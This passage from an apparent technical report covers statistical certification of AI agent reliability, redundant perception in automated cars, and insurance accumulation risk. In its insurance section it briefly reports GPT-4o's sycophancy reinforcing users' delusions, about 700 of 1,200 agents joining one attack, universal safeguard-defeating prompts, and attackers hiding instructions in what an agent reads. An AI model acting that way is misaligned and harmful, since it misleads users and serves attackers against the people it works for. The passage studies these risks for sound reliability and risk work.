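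Separate tests also cannot measure the effect of passing work from one agent to another. An agent's success rate can change when a developer connects it to a different agent, as Mistral Small's did when it took input from Grok 4.5, and a floor calculated from earlier tests doesn't account for that change. The linear program can help a developer choose between designs, but testing the finished chain directly gives better evidence for a guarantee.

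### Upper limits for backups and votes

The linear program that gives a lower limit on joint success for a chain can also give the upper limit on joint failure that a redundant system needs. If the system needs only one of its three agents to work, the developer keeps all the constraints but maximizes x₀₀₀, the share of tasks on which every agent fails. For a two-out-of-three vote, the developer maximizes the total share of tasks on which at least two agents fail.

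The argument about confidence intervals still holds, because the true distribution is still among the possibilities. Bhardwaj and colleagues report certificates only for joint success, but the 2003 paper already applied linear programming to series, parallel and more general structures. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Frechet Bounds* (2025) acknowledges an application of such bounds to software reliability by Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright as part of its inspiration.

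For three refund agents that each fail on 1% of cases, with each pair failing together on 0.31%, the program gives an upper limit of 0.31% for all three failing together, the same as the limit for two agents. We therefore can't prove from data on pairs that a third agent adds any protection, since all the joint failures might fall on the same cases. For a vote of the three, the upper limit is 0.92%, the top of the range worked out for that vote earlier, so measuring the pairs exactly would not narrow that range.

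To claim that the third agent lowers the risk of joint failure, the developer has to test all three agents on the same cases. If there are no triple failures in 10,000 cases, the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the triple failure rate is 0.03%, about a tenth of the pair rate. A much lower limit would require far more cases.

### Checking the results after every task

A Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only if the developer fixes the number of tasks in advance. A team that checks the bound after every task and stops as soon as it looks good enough is more likely to stop after a lucky run. With enough checks, a mediocre system will pass. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) write in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that statisticians have warned about this since the 1940s. They cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted deciding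 whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

Testing by betting avoids the problem. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that a system succeeds on more than 80% of tasks. Let y be 1 if the system succeeds on a task and 0 if it fails. After each task, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(y − 0.8),

where λ is the stake, which the gambler chooses before seeing the result. With a stake of 0.625, a success multiplies the money by 1.125 and a failure halves it.

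If the system's success rate is exactly 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. The developer certifies the system once the gambler has $20. An inequality proved by Jean Ville in 1939 guarantees that if the system's success rate is 80% or lower, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If more than one gambler in 20 could reach $20 and stop there, gamblers would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair or losing game. The developer can therefore check after every task and stop at any time without raising the chance of certifying such a system above 5%.

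Twenty-six successes in a row turn $1 into $21.38, which is enough for a certificate. Each failure cancels almost six successes, so a system that fails once needs 32 successes. A system with a true success rate of 90% needs a little over 80 tasks on average.

A poor choice of stake never makes the certificate less trustworthy, but it can prevent a good system from earning one. A system that succeeds on 85% of tasks meets the 80% target, but with a stake of 0.625, the gambler loses slightly more from its failures than they gain from its successes, so the system might never be certified. With a stake of 0.3125, it would need about 360 tasks on average to be certified.

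The developer usually doesn't know the true success rate, so they can't know the best stake. One solution is to divide the starting dollar equally among four stakes and certify the system when the total reaches $20. The total is at least a quarter of what the developer would have had by betting the whole dollar at the best of the four stakes. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) gives a more general version, in which the gambler can change the stake before each result and the results can be any scores between 0 and 1.

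Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their software on 8,000 simulated systems that each had a success rate of exactly 80% and did 500 tasks. With each of the six stakes they tried, at most 4.7% of the systems were certified, as the theory predicts. Among the certified systems, certification took 14.6 tasks on average with the highest stake, 1.2375, and 403.9 with the lowest, 0.125. The researchers take this difference to show how much a badly chosen stake can delay certification.

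Those times are misleading, because every certificate in that simulation was false. With the highest stake, a single failure loses 99% of the gambler's money, so only systems with a perfect or nearly perfect start are certified, and they are certified quickly. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks would be certified less than 30% of the time with that stake, however long the test lasted.

### The sequential probability ratio test

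The betting test is closely related to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test compares two possible success rates, such as 90% and 80%, by calculating the ratio of each result's probability under one rate to its probability under the other. A success is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely at 90% as at 80%, and a failure is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 times as likely. These ratios equal the gambler's multipliers with a stake of 0.625, which is the stake that makes the money grow fastest if the true rate is 90%.

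Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the tester rejects the system, whereas the gambler in the betting test could go on testing a bad system forever. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether agents still work after a change. In one example, the test has to detect a fall in an agent's pass rate from 90% to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 109. With the same error rates, Wald's test passes the agent once the results are 9.5 times as likely at a 90% pass rate as at 80%, so 20 successes in a row are enough. It needs less evidence than the betting test because it accepts a 10% chance of passing an agent whose rate has fallen to 80%.

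Wald's guarantee depends on choosing both rates and both limits in advance. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) deals with a case where this is impossible. A language model answers the same question repeatedly, and the test must determine when one answer is clearly the most common. The leading answer can change during the test, so the method runs a separate bet on each answer. *CELEUS* (2026) uses related methods to evaluate language models with fewer scored examples by choosing those likely to be most informative.

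### When a certificate lapses

Bhardwaj and colleagues state that the betting test needs no independence assumption, either between agents or between tasks. This is true only if a bad system is defined as one whose chance of success on the next task is at most 80% whatever happened on the earlier ones. Suppose a provider's servers work perfectly on 80% of days and fail completely on the rest. A task on a randomly chosen day succeeds with probability 80%, but on a good day the system passes 26 tasks in a row and earns a certificate. A developer who tests for a single day would certify this system 80% of the time, although the test is supposed to certify a bad system at most 5% of the time. The researchers give a similar example with a success rate of 50%.

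A certificate is evidence only that the chance of success was above 80% on at least some of the tasks tested. To apply it to future tasks, the developer has to assume that the success rate will stay the same. If the first customers send simple refund requests and later ones send complicated disputes, the system may meet the standard at first and fall below it later.

The certificate remains when this happens. In a test of the software, a system earned a certificate, then failed 340 times in a row and kept it. This is mathematically correct, because the 5% limit applies to the chance of ever issuing a false certificate, and later failures don't change what happened earlier. But those 340 failures matter far more than the certificate to someone deciding whether to keep the system running.

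The floor from the linear program has similar limits. Bhardwaj and colleagues restrict it to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents in the test, and they warn against software that reuses a certificate for a new model. They do not know how quickly a certificate becomes unreliable as conditions change. Their analysis of votes also assumes that a simple program combines the results without error. If a language model combines them instead, its failures may coincide with those of the agents it judges.

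A developer can watch for such changes with a second sequential test. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a test that raises an alarm when a model's error rate has risen significantly, but not for harmless changes in the tasks. The test limits false alarms even if the developer checks continuously. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that likewise monitors the average risk since the start of deployment.

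A failure rate averaged over the whole deployment can be slow to reveal a sudden change. If a system fails on 5% of its first 1,000 tasks and on 20% after that, the average doesn't reach 10% until the system has done another 500 tasks. Restarting the count whenever the developer changes a model would avoid this delay for upgrades, but not for a change in what customers send.

Monitoring also requires knowing which tasks failed. If the refund writer makes a mistake and the reviewer approves it, the records may show a success, so the measured failure rate misses the joint failures that matter most. To include them, the developer has to check a random sample of cases, including ones on which the agents agreed, against the refund policy and the original orders.

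## Redundant perception in automated vehicles

An automated car's perception system uses signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect the road users and objects around the car. Pairs of language-model agents fail together often enough for a developer to count the joint failures in a few thousand tasks. A car that overlooked pedestrians that often could never be sold, and a good perception system makes dangerous errors so rarely that a test drive will probably include none.

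### What a failure-free test proves

Suppose dangerous errors occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of driving n hours without one is exp(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A developer therefore needs 30 million hours without a dangerous error to show that the rate is at most one in ten million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would take about 3.4 years to accumulate those hours. A single error raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, and strictly speaking, the developer must start again after any change to the software.

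Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimate from German statistics for 2019 that human drivers cover at least 250 million km for each death they cause, which is 5 million hours at 50 km/h. The target of one fatal error in ten million hours would therefore be only twice as good as human driving.

Gottschalk and colleagues assume that the public will want automated cars to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers, and that perception can take up at most half of the permitted risk. Testing perception against that limit would require about 15 billion km without a fatal error. People would also have to label the recorded images to establish what the car should have detected. In the most favourable case, this would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The researchers acknowledge that several inputs are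 guesses, but no plausible correction would make the test affordable.

### The case against testing alone

Aviation faced the same problem earlier, with stricter targets. Critical systems on airliners must average less than one failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this is reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

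In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test for such rates (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the airliner target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military control system whose reliability rose less than fourfold while its total testing time grew twelvefold. Testers tend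 to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at the problem from the position of someone with no prior opinion about the system. After t₀ hours without a failure, that person should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To establish even odds of a billion failure-free hours, evaluators must either observe the system run for a billion hours without failing or start with strong evidence of another kind.

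Computers can now simulate far more testing than they could in 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this moves the limit on the reliability that testing can demonstrate. They deny having ever set a fixed limit, although others often credit them with figures such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They add that doubts about the test equipment then become more important. These doubts are serious for perception, because if a simulator is programmed to generate camera errors and radar errors separately, the errors will appear independent however many billions of hours it runs.

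### Testing two channels separately

*On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) argues that only redundant sensor hardware can meet the safety requirements on perception, and that it is hard to specify how much redundancy a car needs. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, proposes redundancy as a way around the testing problem. If the car has separate perception systems that seldom fail together, a developer can test each one against a modest target and multiply their failure probabilities. Mobileye later built its design around this idea and called it True Redundancy. One channel uses only cameras, the other only radar and lidar, and each produces its own full picture of the surroundings.

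Suppose a channel fails in a given hour if it makes a dangerous error at any time during that hour. If each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours, which is ten times better than the target. Showing that each channel meets its own target of one failure in 10,000 hours takes about 37,000 failure-free hours. This is slightly more than 3 × 10,000 because the permitted 5% error is split between two claims. Both channels can be tested in the same cars at the same time, so 37,000 hours of driving replace 30 million.

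Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that with two independent channels, their target of 15 billion km would fall to about 260,000 km per channel, reducing the total by a factor of almost 29,000.

The Mobileye researchers did not claim exact independence. They required only that

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

for some moderate number c. They also separated two kinds of error, missing a real object and seeing one that isn't there. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they argued that it would tend to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report phantoms, so the same kind of error would seldom occur in both. That is plausible for some fogs. But fog also weakens the returning laser light, and a lidar in thick enough fog will miss things too.

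Redundancy that reduces missed objects also increases false alarms. If either channel can make the car brake, the two form a series system with respect to false alarms. If each reports a phantom object in one hour out of 100, the car brakes unnecessarily in nearly two hours out of 100, and a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

### How little sharing it takes

If 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both (a beta factor of 1%, the low end of the range for well-designed nuclear equipment), both channels fail together once in about 990,000 hours. That rate is roughly a hundred times the rate expected if the channels failed independently, and ten times the target. Meeting the target would require a beta factor below 0.09%.

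Conditions that are hard for both channels also make joint failures more frequent, even when no single event disables both. Suppose each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000, 1% of hours have heavy rain or fog, and half of each channel's failures fall in those hours. Suppose also that the channels fail independently within any given weather. In heavy rain or fog, each channel fails in one hour out of 200, and both fail in one hour out of 40,000. Over all hours, they fail together about once in 4 million.

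| What the channels share | Both fail in the same hour | Value of c |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | once in 100 million hours | 1 |
| Bad weather in 1% of hours, causing half of each channel's failures | once in 4 million | 25 |
| A common cause of 1% of failures | once in 990,000 | 101 |
| A correlation φ of 0.6 between failures | once in 17,000 | about 6,000 |

Each channel fails in one hour out of 10,000 in every row, so tests of the separate channels can't distinguish between the rows. Looking for joint failures during the same drive wouldn't help much either, because if 1% of failures had a common cause, the chance of a joint failure in 37,000 hours would be less than 4%.

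Butler and Finelli gave a starker example for software. If each program version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would estimate that a system that votes among three versions fails three times in ten billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low. They concluded that experiments can refute independence for unreliable systems but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones.

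The difficulty is therefore in establishing the value of c. To show by testing that c is small, a developer has to bound the rate of joint failures, and testing that rate directly again takes 30 million hours. The separate-channel argument reduces the testing needed only to the extent that engineering knowledge about the sensors can replace tests.

### What the sensors share

Pairing a radar with a camera gives some grounds for optimism, since the radar does not depend on daylight and the camera is not confused by metal reflections. But both sensors observe the same scene from the same vehicle, so they can fail together. A parked van hides a child from both camera and lidar, and mud thrown up by a lorry can cover several sensors at once. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) lists weather, dirt, dust and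 the properties of the target among the influences on sensor performance.

The channels can also share weaknesses from training. If the people who labelled the training images tended to skip pedestrians partly hidden by an umbrella, a camera network and a lidar network trained on those labels may both learn to ignore such pedestrians. Using sensors that work on different physical principles would not help, because both sensors would have recorded the pedestrian.

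Gottschalk and colleagues tested how independently networks fail when they are trained separately. They trained image classifiers on standard datasets of handwritten characters and small photographs, varying the training data, architecture and random starting values. Even the most different networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. For rare errors, that would mean one network fails on about 60% of the inputs the other gets wrong.

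They then retrained groups of up to five networks with an added penalty for making errors together. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit worked better, although the groups still performed much worse than independent networks would have. This supports using different sensors over different training, but it is weak evidence about cars because the views resemble several cameras more than a camera and a radar, and the researchers call the experiments preliminary. Their classifiers also failed often, and the correlation may be different for failures as rare as those that matter on the road.

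### Measured and assumed dependence

Berk and colleagues modelled dependence between errors over time as well as between sensors. A sensor measures its surroundings many times a second, and a driving function usually reacts only to an object that persists over several measurements. This filters out isolated errors, in effect using the sensor as its own backup. It does little against a low sun or a gust of rain, which can spoil every measurement for several seconds. Berk and colleagues treat these brief effects as the source of dependence between successive errors, and model weather that lasts for hours separately, as a change in the overall error rate.

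They assume that a system with several sensors decides by majority vote, and they conclude that test drives can establish its reliability if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. But they demonstrated this on a synthetic case, so they assumed the weak dependence and did not measure it on the road. The ERA Group's project page for this line of research, *Reliability assessment of environment perception sensors*, lists the carmaker Audi as a partner and funder.

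Real driving data is harder to use because someone has to establish what was there. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this step in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*. They reduced object data from the robotaxi company Waymo to whether an object was present at each place, then used a statistical model of redundant sensors to infer how reliable each sensor was. Their estimates were close to the correct values but changed with the method's settings. An object that every sensor misses produces no disagreement between sensors, so any method of this kind must estimate shared misses largely from the model's assumptions.

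*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (Li, Liu and Li, December 2025) presents a copula model of vehicle failures that has the same gap. The model joins the distributions of the time until a driver-assistance system's hardware fails and the time until a cyberattack succeeds, so it does not cover dependence between cameras and radar. Li, Liu and Li acknowledge that no dataset records both kinds of failure in the same component.

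| Quantity in the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Growth in the number of attacks | Fitted to a hacking competition with 48 teams |
| Average life of the hardware, 12.5 years | The system's manual and related documents |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | Assumed; no team succeeded |
| Dependence between attacks and faults | Assumed, over a range of values |

In one of their scenarios, the hardware has a 0.18% chance of failing within 200 hours and an attack has a 44% chance of succeeding. The probability of both is 0.08% if they are independent and 0.14% under a Gaussian copula with a ρ of 0.27. It can't exceed 0.18%, the chance that the hardware fails, so dependence can only about double the joint risk here. For two channels that each fail in one hour out of 10,000, however, dependence could multiply the joint risk by up to 10,000.

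The 44% is also questionable. The teams made 161,559 attempts in the first 56 hours. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, about five should have succeeded at the model's starting success rate of 3 in 100,000.

The results also cannot show the effect of tail dependence, because Li and colleagues started the t-copula runs with a 10% chance that the hardware had already failed. They did this to avoid numerical problems, and it accounts for most of the difference between the two copulas' joint probabilities, which at a ρ of 0.65 are 8.8% for the t copula and 0.18% for the Gaussian.

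### Conservative Bayesian inference

The share of safe systems among those that pass a failure-free test at 95% confidence can be lower than 95%. Berk and colleagues give an example in which only a fifth of the systems tested meet the target, and each of these has a 50% chance of passing. If the others pass 5% of the time, nearly 30% of the systems released fall short of the target. How strongly a pass indicates that a system is safe depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the test.

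Bayesian methods take that prior belief into account, but they usually require a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and nobody can justify every detail of one. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London developed, requires only a partial statement from the engineer, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 100 million hours." The method then finds the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

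Let w be the prior confidence that the rate is at most a, and let r be the higher rate the developer has to rule out. In the worst case, the favourable part of the belief sits exactly at a, and the rest sits just above r, where a failure-free test is least likely to expose it. After n failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is at most r is at least

w exp(−an) / [w exp(−an) + (1 − w) exp(−rn)].

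With w at 90%, a at one in 100 million and r at one in ten million, this reaches 95% after 8.3 million hours, instead of 30 million. It takes about 17 million hours with w at 80% and almost 33 million with w at 50%, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the hours needed.

The saving depends on having good grounds for the prior belief. One possible source is the company's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if n earlier products of the same kind all met their target, a person with no other information should expect the next one to do so with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% would take eight earlier successes, and the company would first have to show that all eight systems met such a strict target. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses have often supported wrong claims that accidents were very improbable.

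The method gives stronger results when the engineer can argue that a program has no faults at all. Suppose the engineer starts out 90% confident of this. After any number of failure-free hours, the chance of a failure in the next period of the same length is at most 2.6%, however the other 10% of belief is spread. Someone who started without an opinion would put that chance at 50%. No one can seriously be 90% confident that a neural network that identifies pedestrians has no faults, but such confidence is more credible for a short program that a mathematician can check.

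### A channel that may be perfect

In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and John Rushby based an argument for redundant systems on this kind of belief. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, while channel B does much less and is simple enough that it might have none. In a car, A could be the full driving system, and B could be a short program that brakes when anything is closer than the stopping distance.

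Suppose A fails on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions that call for emergency braking, and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail, because B will brake. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect) = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000. Showing this directly would take about 300,000 occasions without a failure, while showing A's share takes about 3,000. The evidence for B comes from proof and inspection.

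This multiplication requires that, once we know A's failure probability and the probability that B is imperfect, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen occasion. This condition is weaker than independence between the channels' failures, and it is reasonable because B either contained a fault or did not before the car met that occasion. Learning that B has just *failed* would make a failure of A more likely, because the occasion may be a hard one. If we knew only that B fails on 1% of occasions, those could include every occasion on which A fails, and the system would then fail as often as A, 1 time in 1,000.

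We know neither probability exactly, and our doubts about them may be linked. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the project was badly run, in which case A fails on 0.55% of occasions and B has a 5.5% chance of being imperfect. Otherwise the figures are 0.05% and 0.5%. The averages are still 0.1% and 1%, but the bound on joint failure rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 3.3 in 100,000. A mistake in requirements that both channels follow can raise it further. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that makes both fail every time adds ten times the original bound.

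The argument also applies only to channel B's software. The program that compares a distance with a threshold may be perfect, but it depends on a lidar that is not. Berk and colleagues mention objects that reflect too little light, and if the lidar misses one, even perfect software will not brake for it. An engineer who counts the sensor as part of channel B can't put the chance of imperfection at 1%, because imperfection is then close to certain. The argument covers A's mistakes in interpreting the scene, provided B gets a correct measurement, and the joint failures of the sensors have to be estimated some other way.

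### What standards and fleet data can support

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in car electronics, lets a developer divide a strict safety requirement between two elements that each meet a less strict one. The developer has to show that the two are sufficiently independent, which includes analyzing dependent failures. For the most critical functions, the standard sets a target of less than one random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A camera that works as designed but misses a cyclist against a low sun has no hardware fault. Berk and colleagues therefore considered the standard not directly applicable to validating machine vision.

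Newer documents cover more of the problem. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles, including training data. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence. The safety case should address common causes that could defeat redundancy. Neither document sets a maximum for how often two perception channels may fail together, so the developer has to propose a figure and defend it.

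Fleets now supply some of the evidence. In 2025, Waymo researchers published crash rates for 56.7 million miles (about 91 million km) that its cars had driven without a human driver. Even if a fleet drove that far without causing a death, the 95% upper bound would be one death per 30 million km, roughly eight times the German estimate for human drivers. The fleet would have to drive 750 million km without causing a death for the bound to match that estimate. Larger fleets can drive that far, but it would take several years, during which their software would change and they would enter new cities. Claims about injuries could be supported much sooner, since Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that they require about a hundredth as much data as claims about deaths.

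A company could estimate the dependence between channels by examining its recordings for each channel's errors. Crash rates don't measure this dependence, because most perception errors never lead to a crash. At an average of 30 km/h, 91 million km is about 3 million hours, in which a channel that fails in one hour out of 10,000 would fail about 300 times. If the other channel had worked on all 300 occasions, the 95% upper bound on the beta factor would be about 1%, which would limit joint failures to about one in a million hours. That limit is ten times the target, and the company could establish it only if it had a way to find the objects that both channels missed.

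## Losses across many deployments at once

A company with two refund agents wants to know how often both fail. An insurer that covers a thousand such companies also needs to know how much it would pay if hundreds of them had failures in the same week. Insurers call the risk of many claims from one cause "accumulation."

### Measuring a very bad year

Suppose each of the 1,000 companies has a 1% chance per year of making a $1 million claim because of its AI agents. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, but it must hold enough money to survive a worse year.

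Value at risk is the level that losses stay within for a chosen share of the time. For a loss L and a confidence level α,

VaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α.

If the claims are independent, the insurer's 99% value at risk is $18 million, so it pays more than that in fewer than one year in 100. Value at risk doesn't show how much more. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases:

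ES_α(L) = [1/(1 − α)] ∫ VaR_u(L) du, taken from u = α to 1.

Puccetti and Rüschendorf (2015) report that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, proposed expected shortfall as an alternative to value at risk after the financial crisis.

Now suppose a fault at a model provider makes 400 of the companies claim at the same time once in 200 years. Other causes lead each company to claim in 0.8% of years, so its total chance of claiming in a year is still about 1%.

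| | Independent claims | Shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99% value at risk | $18 million | $16 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | $19 million | about $210 million |

The shared provider makes the insurer's worst years far worse, but the 99% value at risk falls. It falls because the other claims have become less frequent and the fault is too rare to affect a threshold that losses exceed once in 100 years. At the 99.9% level, value at risk would rise sharply to more than $400 million. The insurer's records would also be misleading, because in 199 years out of 200 these customers would cost slightly less than independent ones.

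### Three sources of accumulation

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, divides accumulation into three kinds. The first is a single point of failure, such as a provider that many companies depend on. According to the paper, three language model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that agents run on. An outage at one cloud company could stop many agents at once, and cyber insurers have modelled such outages for years.

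A provider can also cause losses while its service keeps running. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. It sometimes reinforced users' delusions. Software that switches to a backup only when a provider goes offline would have kept using the faulty model.

The second kind is an external trigger that affects otherwise separate deployments. An attacker might find a prompt that defeats the safeguards of every major model, or a court ruling might make thousands of companies liable for something they all do. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could work on many models, but as of July 2026 none of these attacks had caused a major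 loss.

The third kind comes from interaction between agents. Trading agents that sell when prices fall can push prices lower and make one another sell more, even if none of them is faulty. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of about 1,200 agents had joined a single attack.

The first two kinds are common causes, while the third is closer to propagation. An insurer can look for a common cause by asking its customers which models and cloud services they use, but it won't learn from their answers how the customers' agents will behave when they interact.

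### A financial model with a shared trigger

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model how one event can make several things go wrong for an agent at once. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

The model covers a customer-service agent that can take up to 12 consequential actions per session, or episode. In 3% of episodes, an attacker triggers a worse mode of behaviour, perhaps by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. The trigger changes three quantities at once.

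| | Ordinary episode | Triggered episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful financial action at each step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Share of the loss that the company recovers | 85% | 25% |
| Multiplier for how far the harm reaches | 1 | 2.5 |

Some harmful actions are irreversible transfers, which have a median size of $80,000 and are also more common under attack. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 episodes without safeguards. Multiplying the average chance of harm, the average severity and the average reach gives an expected loss of $838 per episode. The simulation gives $1,775, about 2.1 times as much, because all three quantities get worse in the same episodes. The value at risk is $16,764 at the 99% level and $373,084 at the 99.9% level. Attackers trigger only 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%.

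Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters behind these dollar amounts as illustrations and warn against applying them to real systems. An agent with an expected loss of $1,775 per session would cost a company nearly $1.8 billion over a million sessions, so nobody would run it without safeguards.

### Which assumptions matter

The numbers in the table above can be used to calculate a simpler version of the model, which ignores irreversible transfers and differences in the size of losses. The chance of at least one harmful action in 12 steps is 1 − 0.996¹² = 4.7% in an ordinary episode and 1 − 0.82¹² = 90.8% in a triggered one. Multiplying each chance by the share of the loss that the company fails to recover and by the reach gives an expected loss about 240 times as large in a triggered episode as in an ordinary one. Triggered episodes therefore account for 88% of the total expected loss. The expected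 loss per episode in this version is about 4.5 times the product of the three quantities' averages over all episodes, a wider gap than in the paper's simulation.

We can then let the trigger change one quantity at a time.

| What the trigger worsens | Expected loss, relative to no trigger |
|---|---|
| Reach only | 1.05 times |
| Recovery only | 1.1 times |
| Chance of harm only | 1.6 times |
| Chance of harm and recovery | 3.9 times |
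| All three | 8.2 times |

No single change has much effect when only 3% of episodes are triggered. The large loss comes from assuming that one attack makes harm more likely, harder to reverse and more widespread at the same time. This assumption is plausible for a skilled attacker, who would try to do all three, but less so for a software fault. The trigger rate matters almost as much, since doubling it to 6% nearly doubles the expected loss. Nobody has measured this rate for real agents.

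The 99.9% value at risk depends mostly on the irreversible transfers, which the parameters imply occur in about 0.3% of episodes, enough to fill the worst 0.1%. These transfers also raise the 99% expected shortfall to about $166,000, nearly ten times the value at risk. The worst 1% of episodes therefore contribute about $1,660 of the $1,775 expected loss. When Nagaraj and Lee added human review and ways to reverse mistakes, value at risk fell below a limit of $2,500 but expected shortfall never did, so a manager who looked only at value at risk would have approved the system.

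Nagaraj and Lee conclude that companies must make irreversible harm impossible in advance, for example by denying the agent permission to make irreversible transfers. Their proof assumes that reviewers can't stop a transfer. Reviewers could stop transfers in the simulation, however, and the share of episodes with an unblocked transfer fell from about 0.3% to 0.066%. At that rate, a million sessions a year would still result in 660 irreversible transfers, so the advice is reasonable even though the proof depends on a strong assumption.

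### From one agent to a fleet

None of the figures so far involves two agents failing together. Nagaraj and Lee include a correlation of 0.55 between the hidden scores that determine whether each agent is triggered, using the one-factor Gaussian model that banks used for loans. Raising the correlation to 0.8 did not make any of their limits for a single episode unattainable, because each agent still has a 3% chance of being triggered.

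The correlation matters for an insurer or a regulator that is responsible for many agents. In a very large fleet, the one-factor formula gives the share of agents triggered at the 99% level:

| Correlation between hidden scores | Share of the fleet triggered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0.55 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 67% |

Nagaraj and Lee also calculated the reserve needed against recoverable losses at the 99% level. It is $2,245 for a single agent. In a fleet of 256 independent agents it falls to $153 per agent, because good and bad luck average out, and in a fleet that shares one model it is $782 per agent. Sharing a model therefore removed much of the benefit of diversification in this simulation but left a good deal of it, since the reserve per agent was still only about a third of what a single agent needs. Nagaraj and Lee nonetheless describe the shared fleet as earning essentially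 no benefit from diversification.

### When value at risk exceeds the sum of its parts

A company can't reliably limit its total risk by adding up the value at risk of each product, because the combined value at risk can be higher than the sum. This can happen even if the products fail independently. Suppose two products each have a 0.8% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise lose nothing. The 99% value at risk of each is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. But the chance that at least one of them loses money is about 1.6%, so the 99% value at risk of the pair is $1 million.

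If the two products always fail together, the chance of a loss is only 0.8% and the pair's value at risk falls back to zero, even though a failure would cost the company $2 million at once. Expected shortfall is a more sensible measure here. It is $0.8 million for each product, about $1 million for the independent pair and $1.6 million for the pair that fails together. The expected shortfall of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate expected shortfalls.

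Value at risk is therefore often highest under a dependence other than perfect correlation. To find that dependence, an analyst needs a method that searches through possible ways of combining the losses.

### The rearrangement algorithm

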